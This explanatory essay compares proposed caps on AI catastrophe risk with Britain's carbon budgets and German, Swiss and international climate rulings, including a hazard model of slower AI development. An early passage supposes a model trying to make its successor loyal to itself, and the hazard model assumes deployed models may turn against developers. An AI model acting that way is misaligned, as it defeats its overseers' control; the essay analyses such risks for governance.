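The first is timing. If a company can use only a fixed share of its compute for research, most of the delay comes early, while its models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer the delay to come late in takeoff, when haste is more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research and governance. A risk cap would slow companies most during that period, because the assessors' risk estimates would be highest.

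The second is that a risk cap rewards any measure that makes a company safer. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model itself. Slowing down would probably help, but withdrawing the model would help more, and the company would get credit for that only under a risk cap. A company could also lower its assessed risk by using expensive monitoring, or by giving a named person the authority to withdraw internal models. Companies might agree to use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, since all of them would gain room under their caps. A company with strong evidence that its next model was safe could go ahead without waiting.

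The proposal depends on the assessors being roughly right. Companies would press them to give low estimates, and the researchers doubt it is easy to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A government could also use the assessments against a company it disliked. Nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased, whereas an auditor can show that a company used too much compute on research. The researchers also warn that a poorly run risk cap could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

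Theft is another problem. If Chinese companies can easily steal American models or train their own on the outputs, it may be better for American companies to spend more time at low capability levels, where there is less to steal. Assessors who look only at the coming period could easily miss this.

For a similar reason, the group worries that the cap would not do enough to encourage long-run safety research. A company that needs to get next month's risk below 1 percent will invest in monitoring that works by then, and has much less reason to pay for research that might make models safer in three years. In principle, a fixed total would give the company more reason to start that research early, because lowering the risk of later months would make its budget last longer and let it develop AI for longer.

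Nobody has yet shown that outside assessors can produce the quantitative risk estimates the cap would require. The closest example is the risk assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has had employee-level access at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's report contains no such estimates.

### Reactions and later proposals

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the risk cap was the option that interested him most, although it would be harder to implement. He added that a minimum share of compute for safety research could complement it.

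The most detailed objections came from readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's post, and one of them concerned the law. The researchers had claimed that the US government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation. A commenter replied that no federal statute gives it this power, and thought it would take four to six years for Congress to pass one and an agency to write the rules. By then the Automated Coder might have arrived. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is true, but it suggests that Congress might not pass a cap until after a disaster, which the cap is meant to prevent.

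The other objection was that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it when an assessment might stop a training run. A reader who agreed pointed to banking, where examiners have a legal right of entry. Voluntary access seems to be a gap in the proposal that legislation could fix.

Another commenter called mandatory liability and insurance a "strictly better version" of the risk cap. Insurers have money at stake when they estimate risk, while government-appointed assessors might not. But no insurer could pay out after an AI takeover, and no victim could sue. Insurance might reduce the larger risk indirectly by making companies more careful about smaller accidents, such as hacking by AI agents, but it would not limit the total risk.

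The access part of the proposal has since gained support. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. The evaluators would check whether companies followed their stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models were aligned. They would not have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and the plan, as the newspaper describes it, has no numerical cap on risk. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also do not propose a cap on probability. If slowing AI becomes necessary, they would have the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be severely dangerous, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies to move resources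 elsewhere.

The AI Futures Project's later work has focused on compute. In November, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that companies should first publish regular reports on how they use their computing power, checked by outside auditors. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, then proposed capping the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by a year. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that with extra safeguards auditors could keep their errors to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. No assessor could promise similar accuracy in estimating the chance of an AI takeover. But accurate compute figures do not measure how much risk remains,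 and Larsen and Dean say that a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover. They want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable.

By December the group was asking for more than a cap. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland says that getting the risk "very small" would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing. The August example shows why he thinks so much more time is needed. If "very small" meant a total risk of 1 percent, three companies would each have to stay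 below about 0.02 percent a month for 18 months, about a fiftieth of the proposed cap.

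## Planning a path in Britain's carbon budgets and in a model of slower AI development

A government that knows its total budget must still decide how much to use each year. Since 2008, Britain has done this for greenhouse gases by setting a legal limit for each five-year period. For AI, the closest equivalent to a detailed path is an economic model by Li Gan of Texas A&M University, which starts from the AI Futures Project's numbers. In his model, postponing a dangerous step in AI development can reduce that step's risk several-fold.

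### Five-year limits, set twelve years ahead

Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the minister responsible for climate policy must set a limit on Britain's net greenhouse gas emissions for every five-year period and ensure that the country stays within it. The minister must set each limit by 30 June of the twelfth year before the period begins. The limits cover methane and other gases as well as CO2, so they are measured in million tonnes of CO2 equivalent (MtCO2e), which counts each gas as the amount of CO2 that would cause similar warming.

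The independent Climate Change Committee advises on the level of each budget, and Parliament votes on it. The government then has to publish policies for meeting the budget and an indicative range for each year's emissions. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must reply. As the Energy Institute explains, every tonne counts towards the total, so if emissions rise in one sector, other sectors have to emit less to compensate.

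The Act also lets ministers move emissions allowances between periods, through what are termed "banking" and "borrowing" in the official notes to *Section 17*. A minister who expects to miss a budget can borrow up to 1 percent of the next one, which then shrinks by the same amount. For the current period that limit is about 17 MtCO2e, or 18 days of the emissions allowed under the next budget. A minister can also bank the whole of an unused allowance for the next period, after consulting the Climate Change Committee and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

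If emissions exceed a budget, the minister has to tell Parliament how later periods will make up for the excess. The Act relies on public reports, votes and the embarrassment of having to explain a missed budget, rather than on fines.

### The record so far

The government's page on *Carbon Budgets*, last updated in July 2026, lists seven:

| Period | Limit (MtCO2e) | Average per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
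| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 604 | Met, 36 below the limit (1%) |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 556 | Met, 384 below (14%) |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 509 | Met, 391 below (15%) |
| 2023–27 | 1,950 | 390 | Final statement due by 31 May 2029 |
| 2028–32 | 1,725 | 345 | Not started |
| 2033–37 | 965 | 193 | Not started |
| 2038–42 | 535 | 107 | Not started |

Britain has met all three budgets that have ended. It met two of them so easily that the limits may have been too loose, and the third period included the pandemic lockdowns of 2020 and 2021. The surpluses matter because the banking rule lets ministers carry them forward. Carrying forward all 391 MtCO2e from the third period would have increased the fourth budget by a fifth.

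The steep fall between 2028–32 and 2033–37 shows a drawback of planning so far ahead. Parliament set the 2028–32 budget in 2016, when Britain's target for 2050 was weaker than net zero. It adopted net zero in 2019, and the 2033–37 budget was the first to reflect that target. That budget was also the first to include Britain's share of international aviation and shipping, so the real drop is larger than the drop in the table.

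Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, laid the draft seventh carbon budget before Parliament on 2 June 2026, according to Hansard's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026). The House of Commons approved it on 24 June by 238 votes to 94, as CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reported. The budget is now law, set at the level the Climate Change Committee advised. The government has promised a plan for meeting it but had not published one by mid-July.

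Twelve years' notice helps someone building a power station only if they expect the law to last, and a future Parliament could change it. The Conservatives and Reform UK have pledged to abandon the 2050 goal, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, and the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, has promised to repeal the 2008 Act. Jill Rutter, a former civil servant, argues in Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* that political consensus has underpinned British climate policy until now.

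Parliament chose an end point, net zero in 2050, rather than a total to divide up. The total is the sum of the five-year budgets. The seven budgets come to about 13.5 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent between 2008 and 2042.

The system works, to the extent that it does, because a tonne of CO2 has about the same effect in any year. If Britain borrows 17 million tonnes from 2028 and emits them in 2027, the temperature in 2050 will be practically the same. This is less true of methane, which breaks down in the air within decades. The government can also measure emissions. By May 2029 it will know, to within a small error, how much the country emitted between 2023 and 2027, and whether that exceeded 1,950 MtCO2e.

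### A model of slower AI development

Gan asks whether a government could promise both to keep the hazard from AI below a ceiling and to reach each advance by a deadline so that a rival such as China does not overtake it. Parliament makes similar promises when it limits emissions and tries to maintain the electricity supply.

Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example, including its 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and 40 percent chance under a risk cap. He stresses that his numbers are a scenario showing what those judgments imply, not estimates. He used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra, code and editing, and says he checked all of it.

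In the model, one AI company divides its compute among customers, research that makes its AI models more capable, and research that makes them safer. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the company does. The company's AI models also speed up its research, so their capability rises slowly for a year and then very quickly, passing through the top half of the capability range in the last three months.

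The hazard rate at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | The hazard rate per month |
| F | Capability, from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end |
| dF/dt | How fast capability is rising |
| h(F) | State hazard: the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use |
| k(F) | Step hazard: the danger per unit of capability gained |
| S | Safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard |

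The terms state hazard and step hazard come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard exists because a model in use can turn against its developers at any time, and has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Step hazard exists because nobody fully knows how a stronger model will behave until someone has trained it. Gan compares takeoff to climbing a mountain, where the cold and thin air make each day at altitude dangerous, and the climber might fall on any stretch of the climb.

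Slower development raises the total state hazard but not the total step hazard. Suppose a company takes twelve months instead of six to make the same advance. It spends twice as long at each level of capability, so the total state hazard doubles. The step hazard per month halves but lasts twice as long, so its total stays the same. If safety knowledge did not improve, going slowly would therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

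Safety knowledge can reverse this. S measures how much researchers know about making models safe, scaled so that each increase of 0.69 halves the hazard. In Gan's base case the company keeps everything it learns, so what it learns from a weak model protects all later models.

The size of these effects depends on the model's inputs. Gan assumes that state and step hazard are equal throughout takeoff at full speed, and that three-quarters of the total hazard comes in the second half of the capability range. Under these assumptions, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. The productivity of safety research is chosen so that a year's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which requires a month of research at the usual 5 percent share to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because the 40 percent is an input to the model, it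 cannot count as evidence that pausing works.

### How long a safe plan takes

Gan sets the ceiling on the industry's hazard rate at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. He chose this level because a company that slowed down just enough to obey it would use up exactly the year of delay the deadline allows. At full speed, the hazard rate passes the ceiling after 13 months.

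The calculation of the minimum learning time has four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Dividing by 57 takes 5.8 halvings, which is an S of about 4.05.
3. If the company moved all its compute to safety research, it would learn 2.74 times as fast as usual. The gain is small because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. S would then grow by about 0.236 a month.
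4. Dividing 4.05 by 0.236 gives 17.2 months.

No ordering of the work can take less than 17.2 months, because the company cannot learn any faster. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay, but the 17.2-month minimum assumes that no compute goes to making models more capable and that safety research is as productive as the fitted value. If safety research were half as productive, the minimum would be 34.4 months, and no plan could keep both promises. The minimum equals the 30-month deadline when productivity is 57 percent of the fitted value.

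Gan then describes a plan, "learn, then replay", that would keep both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. For the first year, the company spends all its compute on safety research and does not make its models more capable, while its compute quadruples. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late. Capability research needs the same amount of compute as before, but that is now 12.5 percent of the company's total instead of 50, so it can spend 87.5 percent on safety research.

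If safety research is 69 percent as productive as the fitted value, this plan has an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, which slightly understates the plan's benefit because the 75 percent assumes the fitted productivity. Full speed would be more dangerous if safety research were less productive. At half the fitted productivity, for example, he estimates the risk at full speed to be about 94 percent.

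Reaching the 8 percent means giving customers no service for two and a half years. Gan values this loss at 13 percent of the services they would otherwise receive over five years. A company could hardly survive this without outside money, a problem the model leaves out. If a government could show that safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value, a plan with a smaller loss would be enough. The company would learn for seven and a half months and then give customers 39 percent of its compute during the replay, and customers would lose about 4 percent of five years' services.

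All of this depends on how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Britain's planners have good estimates of how much CO2 they avoid by replacing a gas power station with wind farms. AI regulators would have to commit to a ceiling and a deadline without an equivalent estimate.

### The order of the work changes the total

Different plans can obey the same ceiling and carry very different risks. The table shows Gan's results at the fitted productivity:

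| Plan | Longest delay | Stays under the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | No | 75% |
| Slow down only when the hazard reaches the ceiling | 12 months | Yes | 64.5% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay | 7.5 months | Yes | 8% |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay with all spare compute on safety | 12 months | Yes | 2% |

A company that slows down only when its hazard rate reaches the legal ceiling spends more than a year just below it, so its risk accumulates even though it complies every month. A company that does safety research first has a much lower hazard rate for nearly all of takeoff and reaches the ceiling only at the end, if at all. It finishes earlier than the company that slowed down late, and its chance of catastrophe is about an eighth as high. Part of the difference comes from moving compute from customers to safety research, and the rest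 from doing the research earlier.

Unlike a tonne of CO2, a dangerous advance in Gan's model uses up less of the budget if it comes after a period of safety research. The same advance carries about 36 percent of the original hazard after a year at the usual level of research, and about 6 percent after a year with all compute on safety.

Borrowing therefore works badly for risk. If a regulator copied Britain's rule and let a company use 0.02 of next year's cumulative hazard now, the total would stay the same, as it does for carbon. But the company would have used 0.02 on an advance that would have needed only 0.007 after a year of ordinary safety research, so it would make less progress for the same total risk.

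The ceiling alone guarantees little. A company that ran at exactly 0.0492 a month for the full 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly but would need the same learning time. The ceiling can even increase the total risk, because the lower hazard rate can last for many more months. If safety research is half as productive as Gan's fitted value, but full-speed takeoff is still 75 percent likely to end in catastrophe, a company that slows down to obey the ceiling takes 25 months longer than planned and ends up with a risk of about 82 percent.

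A carbon limit cannot backfire like this, because a country that emits less each year and stops at the same date emits less in total.

A company can also reduce the risk without changing its schedule. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines moving compute from customers to safety research while leaving capability research alone. If customers gave up 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during takeoff, and the company used more of the safety compute early, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 percent. No advance would arrive late, so this option does not depend on how long the lead over China lasts. As before, early research is worth more because it protects more of what follows.

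The AI Futures Project would rather have the delay late in takeoff, when AI systems can help with safety research, whereas in Gan's base case an early pause is better. Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage and that its lessons never go out of date. Both assumptions are doubtful, because researchers may learn little about controlling a superhuman system from studying a much weaker one.

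Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff and that half of the early knowledge loses its value along the way. The best time to begin a year's pause then moves from the start to about month nine. But waiting until then only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to 27 percent. Starting too late is more dangerous than starting too early, because the hazard may pass the ceiling before the pause begins.

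Neither of those pauses keeps the hazard below Gan's ceiling to the end. Losing early knowledge is also a serious problem for "learn, then replay". If half of that knowledge became useless, the plan would need safety research to be slightly more productive than the fitted value, whereas 69 percent of that value is enough if no knowledge is lost.

### Waiting does not bring the hazard to zero

An AI pause ends only the step hazard, so it is not the counterpart of net zero. The company still has its latest model in use, and the state hazard continues for as long as the pause lasts.

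How much risk waiting adds therefore depends on when the company stops. At the start of takeoff, Gan's state hazard is 0.00235 a month, so a year of waiting adds less than 3 percent to the total risk even if nobody learns anything. Just before the end of takeoff, the hazard is about 0.6 a month, so a company that paused then with its most powerful model still running would have a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.

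With ordinary safety research during the pause, pausing reduces total risk in the base case if it starts before about month 16. After that, the danger from the current model outweighs the benefit of making the last few steps safer. A later pause would help only if the company also withdrew the model or restricted its use, which would be closer to the real counterpart of net zero. Gan does not include this option, and assumes that the company always keeps its latest model in use. He also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, and examines what changes if it continues.

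If the company keeps buying chips during a pause, it can move much faster afterwards. Gan finds that a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points even when safety research does nothing, because the company then passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. But this assumes that taking a step twice as fast is no more dangerous overall. If rushing makes each step riskier, as seems likely when people have less time to test each model, the faster pace could cancel the gain.

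### When faster progress is safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a broader argument that slowing down may add risk. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. They consider technology as a whole over the very long run, and argue that people who care about humanity's survival should usually want faster progress.

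The model starts with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Some levels are more dangerous than others, such as one with nuclear weapons but no reliable way to prevent their use. Total risk is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. If a dangerous stage has a hazard rate of 1 percent a year and lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the chance would be 22 percent.

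Stopping technological development is the worst option in this model, because the hazard rate would stay above zero forever and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Faster progress helps only if the world eventually becomes safe. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could make the hazard rate fall. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The hazard rate would then rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. Faster growth would bring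 the safer period forward. It would also make the future more valuable, which gives people a reason to be more careful now.

The conclusion depends on several conditions, and AI may not meet them.

Safety has to keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Suppose the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If A grows like (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero, because technology grows too fast for the safety measures to offset.

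A similar concern motivates slowing AI. Much of what makes AI safer, such as alignment research, laws, and experience with weaker models, takes time. If capability speeds up and these do not, the counterexample is a better guide than the main result.

The theorem also applies only if all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that developing vaccines faster while discouraging work that helps people engineer viruses may reduce risk more than changing the speed of everything. A race between AI companies mainly speeds up AI. AI might in turn bring better defences sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

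Finally, the danger has to come mostly from being at a level of technology, not from moving to the next one. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model "transition risk", which is similar to Gan's step hazard, as a hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, as in Gan's model. If it is 2, doubling the speed doubles the danger of every step. Stopping for good does reduce risk that comes only from steps, because the world never takes the later ones.

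Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that good policy could still make faster progress safer in some of these cases. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate may be finite if rapid experiments are disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is an argument against stopping forever, but it does not show that the current speed of AI development is below the safest one.

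When safety research does nothing, slowing down raises the risk in Gan's model, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. If he sets the productivity of safety research to zero and requires the company to spend most of its compute on customers and safety, takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18 and the chance of catastrophe rises from about 75 to 80 percent. At the fitted productivity, the same rule lowers the chance by about 59 points, to 16 percent. The disagreement about speed is therefore mostly a disagreement about what makes AI safer. Extra time helps if AI becomes safer through research and preparation, but it prolongs the danger if AI becomes safer mainly through the arrival of better technology.

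Whether a budget favours faster or slower AI development can also depend on the period it covers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count risk over all time, but they acknowledge that people who care mainly about the near future might have reason to slow down. Suppose the world will pass through a dangerous stage in the 2040s, and faster progress would bring it forward to the 2030s and make it shorter. Total risk would fall, but risk before 2040 would rise. A regulator whose budget ended in 2040 would reject the faster path, while one whose budget had no end date, like Toby Ord's, would accept it. Britain avoids this problem by setting a new budget every five years and tying them all to a single end point, which works because net zero is a state that a country can reach and then maintain.

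## Sharing the total in two climate court cases and among AI developers

Britain's Parliament chose its own carbon budgets. Scientists can estimate how much CO2 the world can emit within a given temperature limit, but they cannot determine Britain's share from the science alone. That requires a sharing rule, a principle for dividing a total among claimants, such as equal shares per person or shares in proportion to current emissions. The Paris Agreement has no such rule. Each government sets its own target, and some people who thought their government was taking too large a share have gone to court.

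### Germany's 6.7 billion tonnes

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55 percent below 1990 levels by 2030, and set yearly limits for each sector until then. For later years, it only required the government to set further limits by decree in 2025. Four groups, which included children, residents of German islands, and people from Bangladesh and Nepal, filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht). The case is usually known as Neubauer, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer.

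To judge the law, the court needed an estimate of how much CO2 Germany could still emit. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) takes one from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert panel that advises the government. The council started with the IPCC's 2018 estimates that the world could emit 420 GtCO2 from 2018 onwards for a 67 percent chance of staying within 1.5 °C, or 1,170 GtCO2 for the same chance of staying within 2 °C. The council aimed for 1.75 °C and gave Germany 1.1 percent of the total, its share of the world's population in 2016. This left Germany 6.7 GtCO2 to emit from the start of 2020.

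A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The midpoint of the two global figures is about 800 GtCO2, and 1.1 percent of that is 8.8 GtCO2. Germany emitted about 1.5 GtCO2 in 2018 and 2019 combined, which leaves just over 7 GtCO2.

The Act would have used up nearly all of the budget. Its limits for 2020 to 2030 added up to about 7 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, including a little over 6 billion tonnes of CO2. Less than 1 billion tonnes of CO2 would have remained after 2030, enough for about a year at the rate of emissions expected in 2031.

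The complainants asked the court to find the 2030 target itself unconstitutional, and the court refused. The IPCC had said that uncertainty about how the climate responds to CO2 could raise or lower the global budget by 400 GtCO2, almost as much as the whole budget for 1.5 °C. Because the estimates were so uncertain, the judges would not treat 6.7 GtCO2 as an exact legal limit.

The judges did find the law unconstitutional for a different reason, because it left too much of the burden to later years. They held that no generation may use up much of the remaining CO2 budget while making only a small share of the cuts, if that would force drastic restrictions on later generations. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so a country that runs out of budget has to restrict how people live. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan the reductions for the years after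 2030.

The court rejected two excuses that governments often make. The first is that nobody can say what a country's fair share is. The judges agreed that other sharing methods were conceivable and that the constitution does not prescribe one, but they said Germany could not choose its contribution arbitrarily or use the lack of a formula to avoid an obligation. The second is that a single country makes little difference. Germany produced about 2 percent of the world's CO2, but the court argued that because Germany depends on other countries to solve the problem, it must avoid giving them reasons to do less.

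The court divided the burden between Germans alive now and future Germans, but did not settle how much Germany owed the rest of the world. Two of the groups, including the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, had argued for a national budget of 3.465 GtCO2, about half the council's figure. Both figures came from dividing a global total by population, so the disagreement was over the size of that total. The court rejected the claim that Germany had failed in a duty to protect people in Bangladesh and Nepal.

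The environmental group Germanwatch says the decision recommended the budget approach to politicians without making it binding. In June 2021, parliament passed a stricter climate law, which moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

### Switzerland's missing number

The European Court of Human Rights went further in 2024, in a case against Switzerland, which had never calculated a national carbon budget. The applicants included Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of more than 2,000 women whose average age is 73. Older women are among those most likely to die in heatwaves, and the association argued that weak climate policy violated its members' rights.

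Switzerland had promised to cut emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, but between 2013 and 2020 they averaged only about 11 percent below. In 2021, voters rejected a law with targets for the following decade. Parliament extended the old law to 2024 and then passed a new one with targets from 2031, which left no targets in law for 2025 to 2030.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the association estimated the missing budget itself. It calculated that, with equal shares per person from 2020, Switzerland could emit 0.44 GtCO2 for a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C, or 0.33 GtCO2 for an 83 percent chance. Under the government's plans, Switzerland would use up the larger budget by around 2034 and the smaller one by 2030.

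Switzerland replied that there was no established method for calculating a country's carbon budget. It admitted that it had not set one but said its climate policy took a similar approach. The judges were not convinced that a country could regulate its emissions effectively "without quantifying, through a carbon budget or otherwise" the limits on them. They cited the German court's reasoning in Neubauer and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

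Because of the words "or otherwise", a government can use another equivalent method to quantify its future emissions. The court also left open which sharing rule to use. It noted that Swiss plans allowed more emissions than "even" equal shares per person would, which suggests that the judges thought such shares generous to a rich country. But it did not order Switzerland to keep to 0.44 GtCO2. It said that it would judge a country's climate policy as a whole, so a single gap would not necessarily be a violation.

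Six months later, the government said that it had implemented the ruling and asked the Committee of Ministers to close the case, according to Greenpeace Schweiz, which supported the women. The committee, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments and checks whether states carry out the court's judgments, kept the case open. Swissinfo's *Council of Europe notes Swiss progress on climate goals* reported that by March 2025 Switzerland had a law with targets up to 2030 and an initial estimate of its carbon budget, which the committee noted "with interest" while asking for more information about the method. Later that year, Greenpeace and 33 other campaign organisations complained in Greenpeace International's *Rule 9.2 Communication from NGOs* (2025) that Switzerland still had not quantified a budget as the court required.

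The committee also invited Switzerland to consider setting up an independent body to monitor its climate policy. Many European countries have one, including Britain, whose Climate Change Committee has a staff of about 40. Mike Egger, a member of parliament for the right-wing Swiss People's Party, told the newspaper Blick that such a body would only add bureaucracy (*Bekommt die Schweiz Klima-Kontrolleure?*). On 30 September 2026, the government told the committee that it would not create one. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment.

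The dispute has lasted more than two years, although Switzerland counts its emissions every year and only had to choose and apply a sharing rule.

### What the International Court of Justice added

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the highest court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe each other over climate change. The opinion was unanimous, though it does not bind states as a judgment would. According to IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*, the court treated 1.5 °C as the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement and said that even this much warming is not safe.

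Some high-emitting countries had argued that the climate treaties alone determine their obligations and the consequences of breaching them. The court disagreed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). States also have a general duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Those that breach it may owe reparations to the people they harm, according to Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere's *ICJ* (2025).

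The court did not divide the remaining budget among countries, but it did strengthen the argument that past emissions create debts.

### Dividing 130 GtCO2

Each country's share depends heavily on the sharing rule. The table shows four ways to divide the world's remaining 130 GtCO2, the amount that gives an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. The inputs are rounded figures based on the Global Carbon Budget's estimates of each country's CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and cement, and on United Nations population estimates. The figures leave out emissions from clearing forests.

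| | United States | China | India | Germany | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2025 (GtCO2) | 5.0 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 38 |
| Population (millions) | 347 | 1,416 | 1,464 | 84 | 8,230 |
| Emissions, 1990–2025 (GtCO2) | 200 | 260 | 60 | 30 | 1,100 |
| Emissions, 1850–2025 (GtCO2) | 440 | 300 | 70 | 95 | 1,890 |
| **Share by current emissions** | 17 | 42 | 11 | 2 | 130 |
| **Share by population** | 5.5 | 22 | 23 | 1.3 | 130 |
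| **By population, charging emissions since 1990** | −150 | −50 | +160 | −17 | 130 |
| **By population, charging emissions since 1850** | −350 | +50 | +290 | −75 | 130 |

If the carbon budget were shared in proportion to current emissions, every country would use up its share in 3.4 years at its present rate. With shares based on population, the United States would run out in 13 months and India in about seven years.

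The last two rows add past emissions to the 130 GtCO2, divide the sum among countries by today's population, and subtract what each country has already emitted. The world emitted 1,100 GtCO2 from 1990 to 2025, so the total is 1,230 GtCO2. The United States has 4.2 percent of the world's people, so its share is about 52 GtCO2. It emitted 200 GtCO2 over that period, exceeding its share by about 150 GtCO2.

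India's share in those rows is larger than the whole remaining budget. India could use its full share only if countries with negative shares removed huge amounts of CO2 from the air. More realistically, a negative share means that a country should cut its emissions as fast as it can and pay for cuts elsewhere.

China owes 50 GtCO2 if the count starts in 1990 and is owed about 50 if it starts in 1850. A later start favours countries that industrialised early, because it leaves out much of what they emitted. A defender of 1990 can say that governments did not understand the danger before then, since the IPCC published its first report that year. A defender of 1850 can reply that the earlier CO2 still warms the planet, and that the countries that emitted it are still richer as a result.

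Germany's remaining budget depends heavily on choices other than the sharing rule. Germany has emitted about 3.7 GtCO2 since 2020, which leaves about 3 of the council's 6.7 GtCO2, but its equal share of a global budget of 130 GtCO2 is 1.3. Both figures use the same sharing rule. They differ because the first is based on a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.75 °C and the second on an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, and because the global estimate has been revised since 2018.

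### Rules that favour large emitters

Grandfathering gives countries shares in proportion to their current emissions. Hardly anyone defends it as fair in principle, but it often enters the calculations indirectly. In 2018, Sivan Kartha and colleagues argued in the comment *Cascading biases against poorer countries* that prominent studies had made rich countries' targets look fairer than they were by treating grandfathering as one of several approaches to equity and combining it with the others. In 2021, Kate Dooley and colleagues argued in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement* that every such calculation contains moral choices, which researchers should state and defend instead of presenting the average of many rules as neutral.

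Some rules start with each country's current emissions and move gradually towards equal emissions per person. Suppose two countries have the same population. One emits 14 tonnes of CO2 per person a year and the other 2 tonnes, and both cut their emissions in a straight line to zero over ten years. The first emits 70 tonnes per person over the decade and the second 10, so a rule that ends in equal emissions can still divide the budget very unequally.

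A 2025 study in *Nature Communications* led by Yann Robiou du Pont found that starting from present emissions in this way rewards countries for having delayed. If allocations reflected equity from the first year, the gap between the pledges of rich, high-emitting countries and their fair shares would be much larger. No rich country could meet such an allocation immediately, because it could not replace its power stations and cars that quickly. The study proposes that these countries should make up the difference by paying for reductions elsewhere.

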